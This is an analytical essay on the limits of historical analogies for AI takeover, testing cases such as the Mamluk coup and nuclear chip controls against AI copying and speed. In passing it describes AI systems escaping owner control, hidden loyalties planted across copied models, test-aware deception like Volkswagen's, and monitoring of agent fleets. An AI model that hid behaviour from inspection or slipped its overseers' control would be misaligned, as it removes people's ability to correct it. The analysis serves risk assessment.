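# How copying, speed, merging and independence from human labor limit historical analogies for AI

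## Why history is used to think about AI, and how to test a comparison

Historical analogies for artificial intelligence compare advanced AI systems with the people, armies, companies or colonies of the past. Writers use them to judge what such systems might do and what might happen to the societies that build them. They come up most often in arguments about takeover, meaning the seizure of lasting control over a state or the world by AI systems or by people who command them. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, or a society living alongside machines more capable than itself, so writers who want evidence about what happens when a weaker party comes to depend on a stronger one turn to how humans have treated each other in the past.

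People usually apply history to AI by listing the risks and finding precedents for each, and such a list can easily reach thirteen risks. Hernán Cortés in Mexico and the British in Australia are the precedents for the risk that a more capable party simply takes over. Precedents for the risk that hired power turns on its employer include the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' household troops, who once auctioned the throne, and the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company that sent armored columns toward Moscow in 2023. The precedent for speed is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 while its engineers watched. The precedent for deception under inspection is Volkswagen, whose engine software recognized an emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test.

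A catalogue of historical disasters is a good answer to someone who dismisses the whole worry about AI as science fiction, because it shows that humans have already done most of these things without exotic powers. It is much weaker evidence of how often they happen. Cases are included because somebody lost, so the catalogue leaves out the mercenaries who took their pay and went home and the expeditions that starved soon after landing. Estimating the danger of hired armies would require counting all of them. The cases also have few underlying causes in common. The collapse of Knight Capital in 45 minutes had a different cause from the danger the Praetorians posed over two centuries.

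People also use history to argue the other side. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews writing, the printing press, the Black Death, industrialization, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds no true singularity, meaning a break after which institutions permanently lost control. Societies absorbed each shock, sometimes over decades. In every case, people did the adapting, working at human speed in institutions that needed other people, so the record is reassuring only if AI leaves those conditions in place. Makrehchi does not rely entirely on this record and allows that AI could still carry extreme risks of a kind the earlier transitions did not.

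### What analogies are good and bad for

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 comparisons for AI, including brains, aliens, slaves, electricity and nuclear weapons, and notes what each leads policymakers to focus on. The choice of comparison can have legal consequences. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison leads to a different answer about whether the weapon is lawful. But the effect of a comparison on people's views has limits. In a 2011 experiment that the review describes, people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority in both groups still favored policing.

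The review warns that choosing one comparison hides the others that were available, and that a comparison can miss a trait that matters or suggest one that does not exist. For example, some researchers argue that developers should publish AI models openly, as security researchers publish flaws in software. Publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders because the maker can then patch it. But if an AI model exploits people's trust, or a weakness in how a society works, a patch may be very expensive or may not exist. The comparison fails because the ability to patch flaws is what made openness a good policy for software.

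Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics point out that a bomb is one narrow kind of weapon while AI has uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the development. Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison never depended on the two technologies being closely alike. For example, scholars draw a lesson from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to hand all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to cement American dominance, and the lesson is that rivals will not see a plan that locks in one country's lead as fair. This lesson applies to AI because it does not depend on the physical properties of nuclear technology. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a policy that worked for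 nuclear weapons is unlikely to work for AI.

That defense is sound for vocabulary, warnings and widening the range of policies people are willing to discuss, but it does not cover predictions. An argument that AI systems will rebel because slave soldiers did, or that a coup carried out with AI will fail because earlier coups failed, holds only if the two situations share the features that produced the earlier outcome.

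### Five source cases

A source case is the historical episode that an analogy is based on. Five source cases, or families of cases, recur in arguments about AI takeover.

Thirteen British colonies in North America declared independence in 1776 and won it in a war that ended in 1783. In the analogy, AI systems outgrow their makers' control, as the colonies outgrew the control of a government across the Atlantic.

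The English East India Company began in 1600 as a chartered company, a private company to which a state gave powers such as a trade monopoly and the right to tax and wage war. It came to rule large parts of India with its own army and tax collectors. Writers use it to suggest how an AI company, or an AI system with a commercial task, might end up governing.

The Mamluks were slave soldiers in Egypt. The sultans bought them as boys, cut them off from their families so that they would be loyal only to their master, and trained them as elite cavalry. In the mid-thirteenth century, the Mamluks overthrew the dynasty that owned them and ruled in its place.

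The conquistadors were Spanish adventurers who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century, starting with forces of a few hundred men. Local allies, civil war and disease helped them greatly, but these conquests are still the standard evidence that a small group can defeat a very large one.

In some failed coups, the plotters seized government buildings but could not get the country to obey, because soldiers refused to shoot, officials ignored orders or workers went on strike. Comparing AI to these coups usually reassures people because it suggests that nobody can hold power for long without the cooperation of many others.

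### Models, instances and four properties

The word "AI" can mean a model or an instance of one, and the difference matters for all of these cases. A model is a trained AI system, and its weights are the file of numbers that stores what it learned. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context (the text and files it is working with). A thousand instances can run from the same weights at once. Training a model and running instances both take compute, which means either the computing work or the chips that do it. No human institution has an exact equivalent, so it is often unclear whether the counterpart of a Mamluk is an instance, a model or the company that runs it.

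Four properties separate AI systems from the actors in the historical cases. Copying means starting more instances of a trained model without training it again. The speed advantage is how many times faster an AI system completes the same mental work than a person does. Merging means combining the knowledge, weights or aims of several AI systems into one system. Independence from human labor is the ability of an AI system, or of a ruler who commands AI systems, to hold power and keep production going without people's work or consent.

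Present AI systems have some of these properties more fully than others. They can already be copied. Companies run one set of weights for many users at the same time, and compute limits how many they can serve. Present systems are also fast, at least for reading, writing and programming, where a model can finish in minutes a draft that would take a person a day. The speed advantage shrinks wherever the work has a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the whole, such as growing a laboratory culture or getting a minister's signature.

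Merging is partly possible today. Engineers can average the weights of models that descend from a common parent, and instances can read each other's notes. Combining several systems with separate experience and aims into one that keeps what was useful in each would be a much larger step, and is still mostly an expectation. Independence from human labor is almost entirely a forecast. People still build the data centers, run the power stations, mine the copper, and serve in the armies and police forces. Anyone whose argument relies on this fourth property is therefore describing a possible future, and should explain how it would come about.

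### The test

Philosophers explain what goes wrong in a bad comparison by sorting the features of the two cases. The known similarities are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and features of the source that nobody has yet established in the other case are the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates these terms with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid's similarities are reasonable, but his argument is poor because few of them have much to do with whether a planet can support life.

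The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who set out analogical arguments in tables in 1966, judged them by the causal relations inside each case. An analogy is strong if the shared features helped to cause the outcome, but weak or invalid if the features that differ "tend causally to prevent" it, however many similarities there are. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks that even this test is too formal and that no general scheme will ever sort good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each inference needs a particular fact about the world to warrant it. For example, nineteenth-century physicists wrongly concluded that light, being a wave, must travel through a medium, as sound travels through air. Their reasoning had the same form as many successful analogies.

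The relevant facts in a historical comparison are constraints, meaning conditions in the source case that helped produce its outcome, such as slow recruitment or a ruler's need for soldiers. The four properties belong to the negative analogy and matter only where they affect a constraint. A comparison can therefore be tested in four steps.

1. State the inference that someone draws from the case, as a claim about AI that could be false.
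2. Find the constraint that produced the outcome in the source case.
3. Ask whether copying, speed, merging or independence from human labor removes that constraint.
4. Ask for whom it does so: the AI systems, their owners or their overseers.

The second step is the hard one, because historians disagree about causes and most outcomes had several. If a property removes one of three causes, the inference is weaker but may well survive. Hesse's warning covers only differences that make the outcome less likely, but a difference can also make it more likely by removing an obstacle that the historical actors had to overcome. The inference is then stronger than the history alone would justify. People tend to skip the fourth step. An overseer who can start ten thousand copies of a trusted inspector also gains from copying, and whether that outweighs what the inspected systems gain depends on who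 controls the compute.

For example, several of the proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon. If the comparison holds, governments can slow the spread of dangerous AI by controlling chips, as they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. The constraint in the nuclear case is that every weapon uses up its own supply of a material that is very hard to make. A state that steals a perfect design still needs this material to build a bomb, and needs more of it for each additional bomb.

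Copying weakens the comparison between controlling chips and controlling nuclear materials. The comparison holds up well for a group that wants to build a powerful model from nothing, because training takes large numbers of chips. But the finished model is a file. As Makrehchi points out, nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone has released the weights. The comparison fails for anyone who steals the weights or downloads a published model, because they need only enough compute to run it. A theft also leaves the original owner with a copy. Running very many instances still takes a lot of compute, so a government that controls chips can partly limit the scale of a thief's operation. Chip controls therefore work best before a model's weights get out, and overseers need to guard the weights as well as count the chips.

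The ease of copying AI weakens one reason for expecting containment, but it doesn't show that dangerous AI will spread everywhere. Companies may still keep their weights secure, or the most important models may need more compute than any thief can assemble. Those possibilities depend on computer security and the chip market, so they can't be settled from the history of uranium. Similarly, if the Mamluks rebelled because of some condition that AI systems don't share, their rebellion is no longer a reason to expect AI systems to rebel, but it isn't a reason to expect loyalty either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy can make a conclusion plausible, often only in the sense that it deserves serious consideration before anyone has tested it. Rejecting the analogy removes that support, but anyone who claims the opposite outcome still has to identify a cause for it.

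## Copying: a trained worker can be duplicated at once

A company that has trained an AI model can run another instance by loading the same weights onto more chips. It pays for training once, then pays only for the compute each instance uses while it runs. A hospital that needs a second surgeon, by contrast, has to find another person who has been through medical school, and that person's education cost about as much as the first surgeon's. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts the decades it takes to raise and train a person with the minutes it takes to start more copies of a finished AI.

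The difference also affects how much it makes sense to spend on training. No employer would pay a billion dollars to educate one engineer, who can work only one job and will eventually retire. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, points out that developers may spend huge sums up front to train a single AI system, because they can then copy it to supply a whole workforce with its skills.

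### What a training budget buys

A rough sum shows how many instances one training budget could run. It uses two rules of thumb about models that read and write text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weights consist of parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. Training costs about three times as much per token. The computer first runs the model forward, at a cost of 2P, and then works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about 4P more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD operations. The same number of operations, spent on running the finished model, would produce

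6PD ÷ 2P = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion.

Suppose that D is 15 trillion, a realistic figure for a large model of the mid-2020s. (Forethought cites Alibaba's claim of 18 trillion for its Qwen2.5 models.) The operations used in training would then be enough to generate 45 trillion tokens. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 1.58 billion tokens in a year, so the company could run about 28,500 instances for a year with that many operations. If it used them up in four months, it could run about 85,600 instances at once. At 100 tokens a second, it could run half as many.

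The calculation leaves out several factors that lower the number of instances. Instances read as well as write, and a programming assistant may read thousands of lines of code before it changes one. Each token read takes about 2P operations, although a system can save and reuse some of that work, and long texts add operations that the rule ignores. Chips also tend to do fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training, because they spend more of their time fetching numbers from memory.

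The estimate also leaves out factors that would raise it. Developers now follow the first stage of training with a lot of practice on tasks, which adds to the computation used in training but not to the computation needed to run the model. They also find ways to run a finished model with fewer operations. And once a company has a product to sell, it can buy or rent more chips than its training budget covered.

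Converting instances into workers is harder still. An instance can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so the 28,500 instances would work as many hours as about 139,000 people. But this comparison is useful only if an hour of the model's work is worth an hour of a person's, and token counts don't measure that.

### Why other estimates run to millions and billions

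The best-known estimate, from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is far higher. Karnofsky imagined the first AI system able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He calculated that whoever built it could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He used the figure to argue that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because they could compete on numbers.

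Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much compute advanced AI will need partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run it. The compute used for training could therefore run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

This calculation is the same kind as the one above, but the answer is about 11,000 times larger, entirely because each parameter receives more training. By the 2P rule, a model that uses 10^14 operations a second to write 50 tokens a second has about a trillion parameters. Spending 10^30 operations on training it would be like training it on 167,000 trillion tokens, which is about 11,000 times 15 trillion. Nobody has that much text, so the extra compute would have to go into something else, such as long practice tasks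 in which the model takes thousands of steps before it learns whether it has succeeded.

The figure of several hundred million copies depends on human-level AI needing an extremely large amount of compute to train and fairly little to run. Karnofsky set his example in about 2036, and his training run needs ten times as much compute as Cotra's central estimate for that year. If developers can train human-level AI with less compute, they will reach it sooner but have fewer copies on the first day. Oddly, this means that people who think human-level AI will be very hard to train should expect the largest population of it when it arrives.

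Karnofsky thinks the first fleet of copies could quickly grow into the billions by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching ways to use the hardware more efficiently. Both routes are plausible, but they may be slow. A firm that acquired a million new employees overnight would have to find work for them, divide it up and check it. Many products also need physical trials, factories or a regulator's approval before they bring in any money.

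Forethought gives a still higher estimate, that by 2030 a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times human hours, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes that an AI system will by then do as much as a human expert while using as many operations per second as a human brain. Nobody knows how many that is, and Forethought uses a range from 10^13 to 10^17. Chips that could run 10 billion copies if the number is 10^13 could run only a million if it is 10^17. The estimate of 5 to 50 billion workers is therefore at the optimistic end of the full range, which Forethought's notes give as 5 million to 50 billion. In the main text, Forethought writes more cautiously of "millions or billions of copies".

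Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from existing chips and models rather than guesses about brains. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. They estimate the number of agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, currently limits chip production, so Li and Bye estimated the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027. They concluded that two years' output of chips would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today.

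Their estimate is the firmest of the three because it doesn't depend on a machine that nobody has built. It covers a whole industry's output, whereas Karnofsky counted what one developer could do with one training budget. Delays in building data centers could lower the number. Today's agents also can't do everything that Karnofsky's imagined remote worker could, so a hundred million agents would not be equivalent to a hundred million of those workers.

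### Present fleets, and what limits them

Companies have disclosed much smaller fleets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The closeness to the 28,500 above is a coincidence. Anthropic's figure excludes customers' use, and it reflects how much work the company chose to give its agents rather than how many its chips could support. There are only guesses for the number of instances serving the public. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, but puts little weight on the figure because an AI instance is probably never very similar to an individual human.

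Copying adds workers at once without adding people to supervise them, and 30,000 agents already need more attention than people can give. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions that August, or roughly a thousand a day for each agent, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

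Since copying the weights costs almost nothing, the number of instances depends on how many chips a company can get and power. Spending on both is growing fast. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent 230 billion dollars on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect the five to spend well over a trillion dollars in 2027. These sums are only a rough guide to growth in compute, because they include land, buildings and non-AI equipment, and some of the extra money goes to higher prices when memory is scarce. Data centers also face local opposition, and many candidates campaigned against them in the American elections of November 2026.

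A government could try to limit the number of AI workers by restricting how many instances anyone may run. Karnofsky doubts that this would be safe for long if the chips remained in place. He uses Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world in which human-level AI exists but runs on only a little of the available hardware. Anyone who obtained the weights and rented some of the idle machines could have a large workforce almost immediately, and so could an AI system that escaped its owner's control. No earlier source of labor could be expanded this quickly. A medieval ruler could buy boys to train as soldiers, but had to wait years before they were useful in battle. Idle chips can be running skilled AI workers the same day, so the stock of chips matters as much as the number of instances running on them.

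### Copies share their flaws

A copy of a trained AI model has the original's flaws as well as its skills. Ordinary software has the same problem. Volkswagen installed emissions-cheating software in about 11 million cars, and drivers could not avoid it by picking a better car from the same line. Similarly, if a certain wording tricks one instance of an AI model into ignoring its rules, it will probably work on the others.

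Copying changes the risk of disloyalty. Suppose a ruler trains a thousand soldiers separately, and each has a 1 percent chance of turning out disloyal. On average ten will be disloyal, so the ruler will almost certainly have some traitors, but loyal soldiers will almost certainly outnumber them. Now suppose a company trains one model by a method with the same failure rate and runs a thousand instances of it. The average is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none is disloyal and a 1 percent chance that all are. An institution that can survive a few disloyal members may not survive if all of them are disloyal, even though copying makes it much less likely to have any.

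Real cases fall between these extremes. Men who train together pick up the same habits and grievances, so their failures aren't independent. Instances of one model don't behave identically, because they work with different instructions and files. For example, a false document that misleads one instance won't affect another that never reads it. But the instances have far more in common than any group of people.

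Forethought warns that someone who secretly made a few AI systems loyal to himself could corrupt a whole workforce, because developers could derive all the rest from those few. It therefore recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, but adds that this won't help if all the suppliers use AI from the same project to design their products.

### The slave soldiers of Egypt

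The long time it took to produce a capable servant mattered more with the Mamluks than in any other historical case. The word means "owned". From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign slaves as soldiers because they distrusted tribal fighters and members of great families, who had relatives, land and ambitions of their own.

Dealers supplied Egypt mainly with Turkic-speaking boys from the grasslands north of the Black Sea. Instructors converted them to Islam and taught them Arabic, horsemanship, archery and the lance. Accounts usually give ten to fifteen years for the full course. The master then freed the young man and gave him arms and often the income from a piece of land. Two rules kept the new soldiers from becoming an aristocracy. The land went back to the state when its holder died. His sons could not join the corps, because they were born free Muslims, and Islamic law forbids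 enslaving them. Each generation of soldiers therefore had to come from the slave market.

Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Saladin's dynasty, relied on this system more heavily than his predecessors. He took power in Egypt in 1240, feared his relatives, and bought about a thousand Mamluks, whom he housed on an island in the Nile. They became known as the Bahriyya, after the river. He could buy so many because the Mongol conquest of the grasslands had filled the markets with captives. Those he bought as sultan had been with him for less than ten years when the crisis came, so many of them can't have trained for as long as is usually stated.

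In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. Al-Salih died that November in his camp at Mansura, and his widow Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death and ran the state with his commanders. The Bahriyya broke the French attack at Mansura in February 1250, and the Egyptian army captured the king in April. Al-Salih's son Turanshah had meanwhile arrived to claim the throne. He gave offices to followers he had brought and threatened the senior Mamluks, who had reason to expect dismissal or worse. On 2 May 1250 a group of them killed him.

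The killing was sudden, but the takeover lasted about ten years, and the Mamluks spent much of that time fighting each other. Retellings in arguments about AI tend to present it as a sudden and well-coordinated seizure of power. The Mamluks first made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then replaced her with a Mamluk officer named Aybak, who for a time shared the title with a boy from the old dynasty. In 1254 Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya murdered, and many of the corps fled to Syria, where they served princes of the family they had helped to overthrow. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257. Baybars, a veteran of the Bahriyya, murdered the reigning sultan and built a lasting state only after a Mamluk army had defeated the Mongols in 1260.

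That state survived until the Ottoman conquest of 1517. Its officers, themselves former slaves, bought and trained the next Mamluks, and a man normally had to have been a slave to reach the highest ranks. The system was much more stable than its leadership. It had 47 sultans in 267 years, and a new sultan usually replaced his predecessor's soldiers with his own. The rule against inheritance held fairly well for officers, but the descendants of one Mamluk sultan, Qalawun, kept the throne for most of the century after 1279.

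A Mamluk owed his loyalty to the man who had bought and freed him, and to the comrades who had served that man alongside him. The Bahriyya were still under al-Salih's command when he died of illness, but in 1250 they killed his son, who had done nothing for them and wanted their jobs. Their training had made them loyal to al-Salih, and he could not pass that loyalty on to his heir.

### What copying changes in the Mamluk case

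Writers infer that AI systems that begin by obeying their makers will later overthrow them, as the Mamluks overthrew their rulers. Several conditions helped produce that coup, including a war, a disputed handover of power and soldiers who felt threatened. Slow and costly recruitment also contributed, and it affected both sides.

Turanshah was in a weak position because he could not replace the Bahriyya. He threatened his best troops in the middle of an invasion, and training another thousand would have taken most of a decade. Copying removes much of this problem. An operator who distrusts one instance can stop it and start another within minutes, and no instance becomes indispensable through long experience unless the operator allows it. Copying doesn't help when the operator distrusts the model itself, because every new instance runs on the same weights. The operator must then go back to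 an older model, buy from a rival or spend months training a new one. A company or army that depends on a single model is therefore in a position similar to Turanshah's, though it could probably replace the model sooner than he could have replaced his troops.

Slow recruitment also held the Mamluks back. A corps of a thousand could not grow to ten thousand by the next summer, and plague repeatedly killed soldiers who had taken years to train. The boys they recruited came by sea through the Bosporus, so the sultans needed agreements with the Byzantine emperors and with Genoese merchants. After 1291, popes forbade Christians to sell slaves and war materials to the sultanate, an early form of export control, but some Genoese traders continued to do so. Since sons could not replace their fathers, every faction shrank as its members died.

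None of these checks would hold back AI systems that controlled their own weights and enough compute. They could multiply as fast as they could obtain chips, and they would not age or have to train successors from childhood. They would still depend on an outside supply, of chips rather than boys, but this is a weaker check. A state that lost access to the slave market began to lose its army within a generation, while someone who already has a large stock of chips can run successive models on them until the hardware wears out.

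For now, copying mostly serves the owners, who hold both the weights and the chips. The Mamluks turned a coup into 250 years of rule by controlling the buying and training of recruits, which suggests that the owners' position could change if AI systems took charge of producing their successors. Companies have begun to hand over some of that work. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Mamluk officers answered to nobody when they chose their recruits, so the two situations are still very different.

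The lesson that loyalty at the start does not guarantee loyalty later still applies to AI, because it never depended on recruitment being slow, but the causes of change differ. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so an instance does not spend years accumulating grievances as a soldier might. Its behavior can still change when developers train it further, when it works through a long and unusual task, or when someone new starts giving it orders. An inspector who visited the Bahriyya in the summer of 1249 would have correctly found them loyal to al-Salih, but would have learned little about how they would treat his son. Tests of an AI model have the same limit if they cover only the masters and situations that its developers thought of. The Mamluks disagreed about what to do next, and some of them joined the other side, whereas a thousand instances of one model might all respond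 to a new situation in the same way.

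## Speed: one side acts before the other can respond

AI "speed" can mean how fast a single instance thinks, how much work many instances get through at once, or how soon a whole project ends. A law firm that wants 1,000 contracts read by the evening can use 1,000 instances that each read no faster than a lawyer, because no contract has to wait for another. Extra instances help much less with a long mathematical proof in which every step depends on the one before, so a mathematician would rather have one instance that thinks faster. Neither faster thinking nor more instances would get a new drug on sale much sooner, because patients in a trial have to take the drug for as long as the trial lasts.

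The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He calculated that a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate applies only to library research, because a study of how oak seedlings survive drought, for example, would still take several summers.

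### The bottleneck formula

A short formula connects the speed of thought to the speed of a project. Suppose a project takes one year, and a fraction p of that year goes on work that an AI system can do s times faster. That work now takes p/s of a year. Everything else takes as long as before, which is 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

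The steps that AI does not speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors does little for a program if parts of it have to run one after another. If 90 percent of a project runs 50 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 of the original time, which makes it about 8.5 times faster overall. A year's work then takes 43 days, and more than 36 of them go to the steps that AI did not speed up.

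Faster thought adds little after that. Doubling s from 50 to 100 raises the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2, and even infinitely fast thought could not raise it above 10. Cutting the slow steps from 10 percent of the original project to 5 percent, with s still at 50, raises the speed-up to 14.5. Anyone racing a competitor therefore has a strong reason to remove slow steps, and a person's approval is often the easiest one to remove.

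The formula assumes that a project has fixed steps done in order. In practice people rearrange the work, for example by replacing some laboratory tests with simulations, so p can grow as tools improve. The formula is therefore better for identifying what limits a project today than for predicting how fast a determined organization could eventually go.

### A company with one week to work

AI research may be the most valuable project to speed up, since better AI could then speed up everything else. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, tries to estimate how much faster that research would go if AI systems did all of it. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

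| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median for a leading AI company | A mixture, as in a fast-growing company | All close to the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

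AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times faster than a person, so each does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year. SlowCorp has only a week to work, and most people expect it to achieve very little in that time, even with a huge number of chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less, which makes NormalCorp at least ten times faster. They argue that anyone who agrees should expect a similar jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, and their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

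Anyone who thinks that slow researchers would cripple a company but fast ones would hardly help it has to explain why today's companies happen to be exactly at the point where extra speed stops being useful. One of the explanations Greenblatt and Lifland consider is that companies have already adjusted their staff and chips to suit each other. Similarly, a wheat farmer who loses nearly all his water loses most of his crop, but a hundred times more water would not grow much more wheat. They doubt this matters much, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless.

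A commenter on the post made a better objection, that researchers may learn most from experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs, and the number of those a company can afford has not grown ten-million-fold. Small experiments on the language models of 2019, however well designed, might never have revealed how to train today's reasoning models. If so, AutomatedCorp's researchers would spend much of their 50 years waiting for results. By the bottleneck formula, if the researchers were faster but no better or more numerous, they would need to speed up 97 percent of the work to make the whole run 20 times faster. The factor of 20 is itself a guess about a hypothetical company. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that much research outside AI may also need laboratories and technical equipment.

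### Evidence from software in 2026

Programming offers better evidence, because developers already use AI heavily and their tools record what they do. The largest speed-up comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Anthropic's Claude translated its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The job cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, roughly 33 times as long.

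Nobody ran that comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The task also suited AI unusually well. The new program only had to do what the old one did, and the agents could use an existing set of tests, which made over a million checks, to find where it did not. The agents had a full draft less than three days after the start, but about 16,000 errors stopped it from compiling. Repairs and tests took most of the remaining time.

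Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but had not published a numbered release eight weeks later. In the meantime, his team went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. Sumner says that Anthropic's own programming tool had already been running on the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer, found evidence of this when he inspected his own installation.

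Ordinary work at a whole company speeds up much less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise could have had other causes, so the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI and compared that with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate of the effect of AI is a factor of 1.46. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

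The firm's reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which doubled each reviewer's load. The firm handed much of the checking to AI systems, which reviewed about 19 percent of changes before and 84 percent after, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure would miss many defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a software company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review.

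The gains from AI also shrink between writing code and releasing software for people to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched records of AI use to the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Automatic completion of lines raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew moderately, and total app use did not grow.

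Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller speedup in releases than in coding to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a 10 percent fall in the cost of AI relative to people would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 percent. A large increase in one therefore achieves little without more of the other. If coding ran 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times faster, the bottleneck formula implies that coding took up only roughly 36 percent of the time needed for a release before the speedup.

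The Bun port is consistent with these modest averages. Sumner picked a job with a clear goal and automatic checks, used a newer model than most of the developers in the two studies had, and could approve the result himself. p is high under these conditions. The average developer also has to find out what customers want and persuade colleagues to accept a change, and AI has so far sped up these tasks less.

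### A market that fell faster than people could react

Slowness is more dangerous in trading than in software review, because a slow trader can lose everything rather than just delay a release. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators that September, the company used a program that set its selling pace by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The program responded to this extra trading as if it were demand and sold faster.

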